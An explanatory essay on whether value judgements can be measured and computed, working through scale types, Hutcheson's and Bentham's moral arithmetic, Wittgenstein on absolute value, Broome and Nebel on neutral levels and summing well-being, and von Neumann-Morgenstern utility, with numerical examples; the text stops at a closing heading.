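# Can value judgements be quantified and computed? Absolute value, relative value and the problem of context

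## What would it take to put a number on a value judgement?

A value judgement is a judgement that something is good or bad, better or worse, right or wrong. People often attach numbers to such judgements. Hotel guests give stars, teachers mark essays, and health services score treatments by how much good they do. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have argued for roughly three hundred years over what these numbers mean and whether anyone could calculate them by a rule.

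"Four thousand cars cross this bridge every day" is a statement of fact. It describes how things are, and anyone with a counter can check it. "The town should have built the bridge further upstream" is a value judgement. Traffic counts are relevant to it, but two councillors can agree on every count and still disagree about where the bridge should be, because one cares more about journey times and the other about the riverbank.

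The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparative evaluation held by a particular person, such as Anna's preference for X over Y. The claim that X is better than Y isn't tied to anyone in particular. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "preferred to" and "better than" obey the same formal rules and logicians use the same symbols for both. But Anna's preference for the upstream bridge is a fact about Anna, and it doesn't settle whether that bridge is better, even for her.

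Suppose Anna reaches for a glass of solvent, thinking it is water. She prefers drinking it to leaving it, but drinking it would be bad for her. Other preferences are self-defeating or aim at harm to someone else. Anna may also want justice in a country she will never visit, and her own life may go no better if she gets her wish without hearing of it. Philosophers who still hope to define welfare in terms of preferences usually correct the preferences first. Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts only the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. But nobody has an easy way to work out what Anna would want under those conditions from what she wants now.

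### Existence, discovery and calculation

The question "can value be quantified?" combines three requirements. There must be a fact about how good each item is for the number to represent. Someone must be able to find out what the number is. If the number is to be computed, there must also be an algorithm, a finite list of instructions that a person or machine could follow to get from a description of the item to the number.

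A value judgement can meet one demand without meeting another. Anna's fully considered preference about the bridge may exist even if no one can discover it. She can discover how much she likes a dish by eating it, even if she has no method for predicting the answer. A ten-line program can score every novel in a library from 0 to 100 by counting commas, but its scores are not evidence that novels have degrees of merit.

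Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether even physical quantities exist independently of how we measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes realists as holding that a rod's length stands in a definite ratio to the standard metre whether or not anyone measures it. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing beyond the operations people use to measure it, so that length by ruler and length by timed light pulses are, strictly, two quantities. Applied to value, Bridgman's view would make a star rating and the price someone is willing to pay measures of two different things, and there would be no fact about which was closer to the truth. Most later philosophers rejected the strict form of this view. Realists also object that if a quantity has no true value, it is hard to say what a measurement error is. That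 objection has some force for value judgements too, since people say that they overrated a film or misjudged a friend, and they seem to mean that there was something to get wrong.

### What kind of number?

Even when a set of items can be given numbers, those numbers can carry more or less information. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) divides measurement into two problems. The representation problem is to show that relations among the items have the same structure as relations among numbers, as "heavier than" among weights matches "greater than" among numbers. The uniqueness problem is to determine how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers once the structures match.

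The usual names for the degrees of freedom come from an earlier dispute over whether anyone can measure human sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years without reaching agreement. One member thought that any law relating a sensation's strength to its stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it would mean to add sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement comes in several forms, which we can distinguish by how far we can change the numbers while they still serve their purpose.

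Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. The first three runners get 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 5 and 289 would record who beat whom equally well, because any change that keeps the order is allowed. The distance between the numbers therefore carries no information. The second runner may finish a hundredth of a second behind the first and a full minute ahead of the third.

Temperature in Celsius forms an interval scale. Here one may multiply every number by the same positive constant and then add another constant,

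x′ = ax + b,

which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit, with a = 9/5 and b = 32. Suppose yesterday reached 10 degrees Celsius and today reached 20. It is tempting to call today twice as warm. In Fahrenheit the same two days reached 50 and 68 degrees, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The weather is the same in both descriptions, so the "twice" came from the place where Anders Celsius's successors put the zero. On the Kelvin scale, whose zero is not arbitrary, the readings are 283.15 and 293.15, and today is warmer by about three and a half per cent.

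Comparisons between differences do stay the same when the scale changes. If tomorrow reaches 30 degrees Celsius, or 86 Fahrenheit, the coming rise equals the last one on either thermometer, since both are 10 degrees in Celsius and 18 in Fahrenheit. Subtracting one reading from another removes b, and dividing one difference by another removes a. Dividing one reading directly by another leaves b in place, so the result depends on a convention.

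Length is measured on a ratio scale, where the only allowed change is multiplication by a positive constant, so zero is the same length in every unit. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, and it is still twice as long in inches, at 78.74 against 39.37.

Suppes and Zinnes turned this into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every allowed change of scale. A false statement can therefore be meaningful. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from Roberts, in which a man says that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo. His statement is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

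The test matters for ratings of value because people average them. When someone rates agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. Suppose one restaurant gets ratings of 2 and 7 and another gets two 5s. The second has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the ratings are only ordinal, we can relabel the 7 as 10 without changing the order, and then the first restaurant leads by 6 to 5. So "the second restaurant has the higher average" means nothing until someone has shown that the steps are equal. Stevens admitted that psychologists average ordinal data all the time and often learn something from it, and statisticians such as Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to letting scale types dictate how to analyse data. Still, anyone who wants to do more than rank has to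 justify it. Theorems about utility, for instance, state the conditions a person's preferences must meet to support an interval scale.

### Hutcheson's formulas and Bentham's sum

People tried to calculate with value long before they had this vocabulary. The title page of the philosopher Francis Hutcheson's first edition of 1725 promised "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, wanted a universal rule for computing the morality of actions, and began from the thought that the public good a person produces depends on how much she wants to do good and on how much she is able to do. With M for the "moment", or quantity, of public good, B for benevolence and A for ability,

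M = B × A, and so B = M / A.

Hutcheson equates virtue with benevolence, which an observer calculates by dividing the good someone did by her ability to do good. If a rich donor with ability 10 produces 20 units of good and a poor donor with ability 2 produces 6, the rich donor's benevolence is 2 and the poor donor's is 3.

The calculation has to be corrected for self-interest. A shipowner who pays for a lighthouse that his own ships need deserves less credit than the result alone suggests, and someone who helps others against her own interest deserves more. Hutcheson wrote I for the private interest at stake and obtained B = (M − I) / A when interest favoured the action, and B = (M + I) / A when interest opposed it.

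These formulas subtract I from M, which makes sense only if public good and private interest come in the same unit, and divide by A, which makes sense only if good has a real zero, as length has. If the zero of M is shifted by 4, which would be harmless on an interval scale, the rich donor scores 16/10, or 1.6, and the poor donor 2/2, or 1, which reverses their earlier ranking. Hutcheson gave no way of fixing the zero or the unit. He also said that an action's virtue grows with the quantity of happiness and the number of people who enjoy it, and that the "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" may make up for smaller numbers, but he did not say how much dignity makes up for how many people.

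Hutcheson also applied the same rules to wrongdoing, with hatred in place of benevolence, so that a partly self-interested motive makes a bad action less evil. Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modernised text as *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good*, points out that a murder done from hatred would then be somewhat less vile if the killer also stood to inherit. Bennett finds that absurd and suspects that Hutcheson derived the rule mechanically from the one for benevolence. Hutcheson dropped all the equations from the final edition.

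Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, moved the calculation from motives to consequences. His *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists seven "circumstances" that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less: intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon it comes), fecundity (the chance that more of the same kind will follow), purity (the chance that the opposite kind will not follow) and extent (the number of people it reaches). Bentham noted that, strictly speaking, fecundity and purity are properties of the act that causes the pleasure, not of the pleasure itself.

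The procedure starts with one person whom the act affects. The user adds up the value of every pleasure the act produces for her, at first or later, does the same for the pains, and takes the balance. The user repeats this for everyone else affected, totals the good balances and the bad balances separately, and compares the two totals. If the good total is larger, the act tends to the good of the community.

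These instructions are clear enough that a clerk could follow them if given the numbers. Duration can be measured in minutes, delay in days, certainty as a probability and extent as a headcount, but intensity has no unit. Bentham does not say what one degree of intensity is, or whether a pleasure twice as intense as another but half as long has the same value. Mitchell (1918), in *Bentham's felicific calculus*, wrote that Bentham had to assume that intensity can be expressed in numbers, that one person's happiness can be added to another's, and that money can serve as a common denominator for different kinds of feelings.

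A missing unit does most harm when we add up different people's balances. Suppose a new road gives Anna a balance of +3 and her neighbour a balance of −2. The total is +1, so the road counts as good. But nothing in the procedure makes a 1 on Anna's sheet equal to a 1 on her neighbour's. If we double the neighbour's figures, the comparisons among his own pleasures and pains stay the same, but the total becomes −1 and the road counts as bad.

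Bentham did not expect anyone to run the full sum before every moral judgement. He wanted people to keep it in view as an ideal, and thought their deliberations would be more exact the closer they came to it. He also claimed that people already reason this way about property. The price of an estate depends on how long the buyer will hold it, how certain the title is and how soon possession begins. Bentham conceded that intensity "is never thought of" in such dealings, because it depends on how each owner will use the land. This is a large concession, because the same holds for simpler goods. Whether a load of wood is worth more to someone than a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to light a fire or build a wall.

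### One meal, two numbers

In this report, the subject is the person or system that values something. The frame is the standard, comparison set or reporting scale the subject uses to value it. The context is everything other than the thing itself that can change its value or the judgement of it, including the frame.

Anna hasn't eaten since breakfast when she comes home, has a bowl of lentil stew and rates it 7 out of 10. For the next week, she eats every evening at a friend's very good restaurant. Then she has the stew again, made from the same recipe with lentils from the same shop, and rates it 5.

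Her hunger may explain the drop. It was part of the context, and what people want to eat varies with their blood sugar. If so, the stew may really have been worth more to her on the first evening, when she needed it, and both ratings could be correct. Alternatively, her frame of reference may have changed. She may now compare the stew with her friend's cooking instead of her own, or she may have enjoyed it just as much but now reserve a 7 for something better. A third possibility is that Anna's taste has changed, because a week of careful cooking has trained her palate and she no longer likes what she used to like.

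A score of 7 followed by a 5 doesn't show whether the difference came from the subject, the frame, the rest of the context or some mixture of them.

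## What is the difference between absolute and relative value?

Anna's two ratings might suggest that the value of a bowl of stew is relative, which could mean three things. The stew may be good only by some standard, such as flavour or cheapness, and nothing makes that standard the right one. It may be better or worse than other meals, but there is no level at which a meal becomes good. Or it may be good for Anna and not for anyone else. People call the opposite of each claim "absolute" value, and someone can accept one claim while rejecting the other two.

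### Good by a standard

*Lecture on Ethics*, a talk Wittgenstein gave in 1929 (Wittgenstein, 1965), starts from everyday uses of the word "good". A good chair serves a predetermined purpose, and a good pianist can play pieces of a certain difficulty with a certain dexterity. Something has this kind of relative value when it meets a given standard or serves a given end.

Wittgenstein then imagines two conversations. In the first, someone watches him play tennis and tells him he plays badly. He answers that he knows, but doesn't want to play any better, and the critic can only say, "Ah then that's all right." In the second, he has told a preposterous lie, someone tells him he is behaving like a beast, and he gives the same answer. This critic replies that he ought to want to behave better. Wittgenstein calls the criticism of the lie a judgement of absolute value, because it applies to him whatever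 he wants.

Wittgenstein argues that relative judgements only state facts. "This is the right way to Granchester" means that this is the way to go if you want to get there in the shortest time. "He is a good runner" means that he runs a certain number of miles in a certain number of minutes. Once we spell out the standard, these sentences no longer look like value judgements. But Wittgenstein claims that no statement of fact can ever be or imply a judgement of absolute value.

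Wittgenstein imagined an omniscient person who writes down the movements of all bodies and the states of mind of everyone who has ever lived. The book would include every relative judgement, and it would describe a murder in full physical and psychological detail, along with the grief and rage of the people who heard about it. But it would contain no ethical judgement, and the murder would be on the same level as a falling stone. An absolutely right road would be one that everybody, on seeing it, had to take with logical necessity or else feel ashamed, and he thought nothing in the world has that power. He concluded that talk of absolute value is nonsense, though he respected the urge behind it and said he would never ridicule it.

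### Testing the argument

The author of the book of all facts records only bodies and states of mind, yet Wittgenstein says that the book would contain every true proposition. Anyone who believes in moral facts will deny this, because an author who knew everything would also have to record facts about what is wrong. The example still shows that we can't derive a verdict on what happened from a description of it by logic alone.

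Tukiainen (2011), in *On Wittgenstein's Claim That Ethical Value Judgments Are Nonsense*, argues that the problem lies in the idea of absolute value itself. On his reading, which relies heavily on Wittgenstein's earlier work, absolute value is so independent of the facts that one of two identical worlds could be absolutely good and the other absolutely evil. Nobody could have grounds for saying which was which, so such judgements are nonsense by definition, whatever theory of language we hold. But people who think cruelty is wrong whatever anyone wants don't usually believe this. They think it is wrong because of what cruelty is like. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held a similar view about things that are good in themselves, and would have denied that one of two identical paintings could be sublime and the other banal. Wittgenstein's division leaves out value that depends on the facts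 but not on anyone's wishes.

The conversation about the lie has a different weakness, because rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. A guest who makes personal remarks is rude even if he has no interest in manners, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to stop. In 1972 the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that the same is true of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) quotes her as saying that someone who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". On this view, the liar has behaved badly by the moral standard, but he has a moral reason to be honest only if he cares about something such as other people's welfare. Foot had earlier argued that everyone has reason to be virtuous, and she revised her position more than once. Still, her comparison shows that the critic's refusal to say "that's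 all right" doesn't prove that morality binds people in a way that etiquette doesn't.

### Is all "good" relative to an end?

Stephen Finlay builds the relativity into the meaning of the words. Finlay (2014), in *Confusion of Tongues*, argues that we can define "good", "ought" and "reason" in entirely non-normative terms. To call something good is, roughly, to say that it makes some end more likely, where the conversation makes clear which end the speaker has in mind. With e for the end, X is good relative to e when

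P(e | X) > P(e | not X).

Suppose Anna and a friend want to reach Granchester before dark. Their chance is 90 per cent with a map and 60 per cent without one. Then "It's good that you brought the map" is true, and anyone who knows the two probabilities can check it.

A sentence's meaning can differ from what a speaker uses it to do. *Confusion of Tongues* (2015), a review of Finlay's book in *Analysis*, gives the example of telling someone who is kicking a photocopier, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." Strictly, this describes how the machine works, but it also serves as advice because the person obviously wants a scan. Finlay's *Oughts and ends* (2008) explains moral language in a similar way. It treats unconditional uses of "ought", such as "You ought to want to behave better", as rhetorical uses of an "ought" that is really about means to an end. By leaving the end out, the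 speaker talks as if the listener already shared it.

The obvious objection is that moral claims don't seem to be relative to anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, J. L. Mackie agreed that people sometimes use "good" in a non-relative sense, and concluded that they are mistaken when they do. Finlay hopes to avoid that conclusion about ordinary moral judgements, but The Philosophers' Magazine's *Confusion of Tongues* points out that his theory still implies that the many people who believe, on reflection, that their moral claims are true in an absolute sense are badly mistaken. His theory also makes some shocking judgements technically true. If a dictator's end is to stay in power and a massacre makes that more likely, the massacre is good relative to that end. This may only mean that the massacre would work, which its critics need not deny. But it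 is hard to believe that they disagree with the dictator only about which end to pursue, and that nothing makes one end better than the other.

Another objection concerns choices that involve several ends. In *The End-Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons*, Evers notes that someone ought to do something, it seems, exactly when the balance of reasons favours it. He tried to define the weight of reasons by probabilities, as Finlay's theory suggests, and found that the result couldn't explain this connection. Suppose the map makes Anna more likely to arrive before dark but less likely to have a good conversation on the way. She can learn from the probabilities how much the map helps one end and hinders the other, but she also needs to know how much each end matters.

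The same gap appears whenever we compute a standard-relative judgement. Suppose the road to Granchester takes 35 minutes and the river path takes 45. A route planner set to find the fastest way picks the road, and one set to find the quietest way may pick the path. Both can be correct, but nothing on the map makes speed or quiet the right standard. Anna could add a rule for choosing between them, such as "pick whichever makes for the more enjoyable afternoon", and the planner could apply it, but someone would still have to choose enjoyment as the standard.

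### Properties that make things better

Realists reply that there is more fact in value judgements than this picture allows. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, argues that if one knife is better than another, it must have some property that makes it so, such as a sharper blade. He calls P a better-making property, for a given value and two objects a and b, when

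P(a) & ¬P(b) ⊃ a ≻ b.

If a has a better-making property P and b lacks it, then a is better than b by that value. Such a property can be as complicated as we like, and it determines which is better when the other relevant features are equal.

Rast argues that these properties must be objective, or at least shared between people, because believing that something has them is not enough. If Alice thinks one knife is cheaper than another and learns that it isn't, she says she misjudged the knife, not that her values have changed. Desire doesn't work like this. If Alice wants a job that turns out to be miserable, it is still true that she wanted it, but she will take back her claim that it was better for her than the alternatives.

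Matters of taste seem to be an exception. If Alice says that chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla and Bob says the opposite, no fact seems to settle who is right. Rast answers that they don't disagree, since each can accept that the other is reporting a preference, and he doesn't count such remarks as value comparisons in the strict sense. This answer protects his thesis partly by excluding the cases that fit it worst.

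Even for knives, the properties alone don't determine which is better. Suppose one knife scores 3 for its handle and 5 for its blade, and another scores 5 for its handle and 3 for its blade. If we add the scores, the knives are equal at 8. If we count the blade double, the first scores 13 and the second 11. We can't find out whether to double it by examining the knives. Rast accepts that we need a theory of which properties count and how to combine them, and he thinks we should choose among such theories by how well they explain things and fit together. He leaves open whether there are moral facts for the best theory to match, so his realism is compatible even with Mackie's scepticism. Whether value comes in real amounts, as some realists believe, is a separate question.

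### From "better" to "good"

If we had ranked every possible dinner from worst to best, would we also know which dinners were good? Broome (1993) argues in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* that anything we can say with "good" we can also say with "better than". For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. When we call something good, we compare it with an obvious alternative, much as we compare the Mississippi with a typical river when we call it wide.

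Width has an absolute zero, so "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower. Broome denies that goodness has an absolute zero, and thinks that philosophers have gone wrong by looking for one. Thomas Nagel, for instance, asked whether it is a terrible thing to die at 82. Broome thinks that once we know it is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, there is almost nothing left to ask.

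The best candidate for a natural zero is an empty life, one with nothing good or bad in it, such as the life of someone who is never conscious. Broome accepts that such a life has zero wellbeing. But we can still ask whether it would have been better if the person had never lived, and someone might reasonably say yes. So zero wellbeing doesn't by definition mean zero goodness. To know whether it is good that someone lives a certain life, we have to compare the world in which they live it with a world in which they don't, because ranking lives against one another won't tell us.

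Likewise, if Anna scores two dinners 5 and 3 on an interval scale, she could equally well have scored them −5 and −7. The signs of the numbers mean nothing until we know where "no dinner" falls. If it falls at 4 on the original scale, the first dinner is worth cooking and the second isn't. If it falls at 6, neither is worth cooking, though the first is still better than the second.

"Better" doesn't imply "good". Burning a thumb is better than burning the whole hand, but it is still bad. In *Detaching Betterness From Value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) asks whether one thing can be better than another when neither has any value, good or bad. Someone might think that a yellow spot improves a blank canvas without thinking that the spotted canvas is good or that the blank one was bad. Or the owner of an armchair might say its new position is better because he can now reach the lamp without getting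 up.

The chair's new position may be useful without having value for that reason. Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that "instrumental value" may describe only being a means to something, and so may not be a kind of value, just as quicksilver is not a kind of silver. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter. A computer can store "the spotted canvas is better" without storing a value for either canvas. But to know whether either is worth having, we need to compare it with having no canvas.

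### One neutral level or many?

The neutral point matters most when a choice affects how many people will ever live. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, sets out a formula that Broome proposed in later work. If wᵢ is the wellbeing of person i over a whole life, and ν is the neutral level, the value of a world is

Σ(wᵢ − ν),

with the sum running over everyone who exists in it. Adding someone above ν makes the world better, and adding someone below ν makes it worse.

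Suppose one world contains only Adam, at 30, and Eve, at 40. Another contains Adam, Eve and a hundred other people, all 102 of them at 3. If ν is 1, the small world scores 29 + 39 = 68 and the large one scores 102 × 2 = 204. If ν is 3, the small world scores 64 and the large one scores 0. The large world's score minus the small world's is 236 − 100ν, so the ranking reverses when ν passes 2.36. If both worlds had the same number of people, ν would cancel out and we could compare them without knowing its value.

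Many people doubt that such a single level exists. They think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself if the person's life falls within a wide range between terrible and wonderful. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shares this intuition but argues that we have to give it up.

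Suppose that adding a third person, Cain, would leave the world exactly as good as before whether he was at level 1 or level 3. Then the two worlds with Cain must be equally good. But they contain the same people, and one is better because Cain is better off in it and nobody is worse off. At most one level can therefore be neutral in the sense of leaving the world equally good. Anyone who wants a neutral range has to say that the worlds with and without Cain are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

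Broome thinks that this way out fails too. Rabinowicz illustrates his objection with these levels of wellbeing:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal. So C can't be worse than A. But moving from A to C harms Eve, which is bad, and adds Cain, which is neutral, so the move as a whole ought to be bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up the harm. He worries mainly about cases like global warming, which will kill a great many people and also change how many are ever born. If the change in population is greedily neutral, it may cancel out the badness of the deaths. Broome finds that absurd and concludes that there is at most one neutral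 level.

Rabinowicz defends the range. He says that calling an addition neutral meant only that it makes the world neither better nor worse. We can ignore an addition in the total only if it leaves the world exactly as good as before, and the intuition doesn't imply that. He adds that Broome's own theory is greedy too, because Broome thinks that the neutral level is vague. If ν could be anywhere from 1 to 3, there is no definite answer to whether the small world or the large one is better. Rabinowicz's reply seems right as a defence of the range's consistency, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose. Broome himself says that the practical problem is equally hard on either view.

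Fixing ν precisely would bring other problems. Suppose zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and we set ν at 3. Then adding one miserable life at −2 changes the total by −5, while adding six mildly good lives at 2 changes it by −6, so adding the miserable life is better. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. If we set ν at 0 instead, 600 lives at 1 add more value than ten lives at 50. A large enough number of barely worthwhile lives will then outweigh any number of excellent ones, which is the repugnant conclusion. Bykvist (2007) argues that Broome should choose 0 and accept the repugnant conclusion as the lesser evil.

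### Good for whom?

If ν is 3, a life at level 2 makes the world worse even though it is good for the person living it. This is possible only if being good for someone differs from being simply good. Being good for someone also differs from meeting that person's own standard, since the solvent was bad for Anna even though she wanted to drink it.

One way to connect the two is to define what is good simply as the sum of what is good for each person. The road that gives Anna +3 and her neighbour −2 is then good overall, provided that their units match. Foot took a different view in a 1985 article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that when people seem to call something good simply, they may be saying that it is good for somebody they haven't mentioned. Voorhoeve reports that she was wary of assuming that "How good is this state of affairs?" makes sense as philosophers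 ask it, and that she traced talk of good states of affairs back to what a benevolent person should want. If she was right, a council could work out how the road affects Anna and her neighbour, but there might be no further fact for it to calculate about how good the road is overall.

Those who do want a total have to decide what to include. People say that an outfit won't be good for your tan line, just as they might say that something won't be good for your health. Nobody thinks we should count what is good for tan lines, but we can't rule it out from the word "for" alone.

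## Can goodness be measured, and on what kind of scale?

A council that wants to know how good a road is for the whole town has to add up amounts of good, which a ranking can't provide. In *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value*, Ralph Wedgwood distinguishes three ways we might measure such amounts. We might join good things together so that their values add up, as lengths do, work out the amounts from choices between gambles, or compare the gap in value between two things with the gap between two others. Each method needs a different relation among the things we value, and the scale we get depends on that relation.

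### Joining things end to end

Two one-metre rods laid end to end reach as far as a two-metre rod, which is why we can say that the longer rod is twice as long. Theorists call this extensive measurement. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel asks whether we can measure well-being (how good things are for a person) in the same way.

Write a ≽ b when rod a is at least as long as rod b, a ≻ b when it is longer, and a ∘ b for the two rods joined. Any two rods must be comparable, and the comparisons must be transitive. When we join three rods, it must not matter which two we join first. Joining the same rod to both a and b must never change which is longer, a condition that Nebel calls Independence. Finally, no rod can be infinitely longer than another. The Archimedean condition rules this out by requiring that if a ≻ b, then for any rods c and d there is a number n such that

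na ∘ c ≽ nb ∘ d,

where na is n copies of a joined together. However small the advantage of a over b, enough copies of it make up for any head start that d has over c.

If all these conditions hold, we can give every rod a number u so that longer rods get higher numbers and

u(a ∘ b) = u(a) + u(b).

This is a ratio scale because we are free to choose only the unit. Zero is fixed as the value of anything that makes no difference when we join it to something else.

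Broome's formula for the value of a population needs someone to supply the neutral level ν. Nebel objects that calling a level of well-being zero doesn't make it a level at which there is no well-being. Similarly, if two bowls of water are each at 2 degrees Celsius, their distances from freezing point add up to 4 degrees, but they don't have a combined temperature of 4 degrees.

Distances are enough if the road affects a fixed group of residents whose well-being is measured in the same units, because the zero cancels out. The problem is harder when the number of people changes. Nebel points out that if well-being has only an interval scale, and our ranking of populations mustn't depend on where we put the zero, then, given modest further assumptions, adding a person makes the world better exactly when that person's life is above average. In a world where everyone is in agony, it would therefore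 be good to create more people in slightly milder agony. Nebel finds this unacceptable and concludes that we must either find a ratio scale for well-being or let the ranking depend on more than the measurements on an interval scale.

The scale also depends on how we join things. If we put a three-metre rod and a four-metre rod end to end at right angles, their free ends are five metres apart. If we counted this as joining them, all the conditions would still hold, but the numbers that add up would be the squares of the ordinary lengths (9 + 16 = 25), and a two-metre rod would count as four times as long as a one-metre rod. So we can't accept just any operation that fits the conditions, and Nebel looks for a natural one.

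### Can we join lives?

The closest counterpart to laying rods end to end is putting one stretch of a life after another. To add Anna's well-being to her neighbour's, we would imagine one long life whose first part is as good as Anna's whole life and whose second part is as good as her neighbour's. But Independence implies that the order of the parts never matters. A life that goes from misery to happiness would be no better than one that goes the other way, and years of astronaut training would be worth no more if they were followed by a spaceflight than by something else equally good. The Archimedean condition implies that a long enough series of barely worthwhile minutes would make a better life than a splendid one of any length.

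Dropping the Archimedean condition doesn't help much if we keep Independence. Suppose eighty splendid years, every minute as good as the next, are better than any number of barely worthwhile minutes. Eighty years contain about 42 million minutes. If some number of barely worthwhile minutes, say a billion, could match one splendid minute, then 42 million times as many could match all eighty years, which contradicts the supposition. So a single splendid minute would have to be better than any number of barely worthwhile ones, which is hard to believe.

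We could instead put whole lives side by side, as members of a population, but then we have to say what grows when we add people. If it is the goodness of the population, one population is better than another exactly when it has more total well-being. Egalitarians deny this. They may think that a rich village is better than a slightly less rich one, but reverse the ranking once each village merges with the same poor one, because the richer village creates more inequality. If it is the amount of well-being the population contains, we come close to assuming what we wanted to show. Nebel draws a comparison with density. A heap of feathers, however large, doesn't contain more density than an anvil. What grows could also be how good the lives are for the people living them. But if every life in one population is better than every life in another, it seems natural to say the first population is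 better for its members, however many members the second has.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested imagining that you had to live everyone's lives one after another. The goodness of the whole sequence would then be goodness for someone. But this makes adding well-being depend on a controversial theory of personal identity, on which you could live Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's without remembering the first. It also implies that if your life is good, living it again would be better for you, but many people who think their lives are good wouldn't want to. And like the other ways of joining lives, it assumes that the value of a life doesn't depend on what happens before, after or alongside it.

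Nebel's most elaborate proposal combines facts instead of lives. Suppose some facts are good for Anna in the most basic way, such as the fact that she is happy today. We replace each of them with an equally good fact that doesn't interact with the others, do the same for her neighbour, and imagine one person of whom all the replacements are true. This allows for wholes whose value isn't the sum of the values of their parts. But it works only if each person has finitely many basic facts, and if the whole collection could always be true of some possible person. Nebel thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident of this. He concludes that philosophers shouldn't take the sum of well-being for granted, not that it doesn't exist.

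Wedgwood goes further and rejects extensive measurement as a model for value, though he still finds a use for addition. When Anna weighs the quiet of the river path against the speed of the road, a sum may correctly describe how the values behind her reasons determine which route is more worth choosing. On his view, the sum relates some values to another value, rather than combining two amounts into a larger amount of the same thing, as happens with the lengths of rods.

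### Choosing among gambles

Anna is deciding whether to spend Saturday at the museum or at the beach. She would most like a sunny day at the beach (A), then the museum (B), and then a rainy day at the beach (C). She goes to the beach if the forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of sun, and to the museum if it gives 60 per cent. At 70 per cent she doesn't mind which. So for her, B is as good as a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C.

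If we give A the number 1 and C the number 0, the beach at 70 per cent has an expected utility, or average weighted by the chances, of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7,

so B gets 0.7. But we chose 1 and 0 ourselves. We could just as well multiply every number by 100 and add 20:

| | A (sun) | B (museum) | C (rain) | (A − B) / (B − C) | B / A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 3/7 | 0.7 |
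| Second scale | 120 | 90 | 20 | 3/7 | 0.75 |

The second set of numbers fits Anna's choices equally well, because 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 is 90. On both scales, the step from the museum to a sunny beach is three sevenths of the step from a rainy beach to the museum. But the museum's number is 70 per cent of the sunny beach's on one scale and 75 per cent on the other, so we can't learn anything about Anna from either percentage. A scale on which we can compare the sizes of steps in this way, but not the ratios of the numbers themselves, is called an interval scale.

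An ordinal scale wouldn't be enough for expected utility. Rast (2024), in *Does "Better Than" Have a Common Scale?*, gives the example of someone whose utility for money is its square root. She prefers $800 for certain to a 50 per cent chance of $2,000, since √800 is about 28.3 and half of √2000 is about 22.4. Squaring the utilities would keep their order, but the gamble would then have the higher expected utility, 1,000 against 800. Rast thinks a ratio scale would suit expected utility better than an interval scale, because 0 times any probability is 0, while on another interval scale the same outcome might have a utility of 32, and the probability would then make a difference. But his example leaves out what happens if the outcome doesn't occur. Once we include every possible outcome, the probabilities sum to 1, so adding 32 to every utility adds 32 to the expected utility of every gamble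 without changing their order.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms that someone's preferences must satisfy for the method to work. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists four: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness means that Anna either prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes one gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third. Continuity means that if she ranks the museum between the two days at the beach, some chance of sun makes her indifferent between the museum and the beach. Someone who would refuse even the tiniest risk of death for a nicer afternoon violates continuity. Independence means that if Anna prefers the museum to the cinema, she also prefers a coin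 flip between the museum and staying at home to one between the cinema and staying at home.

If Anna's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function that gives one gamble a higher expected utility than another exactly when she prefers it. The function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

### Does utility measure how good something is?

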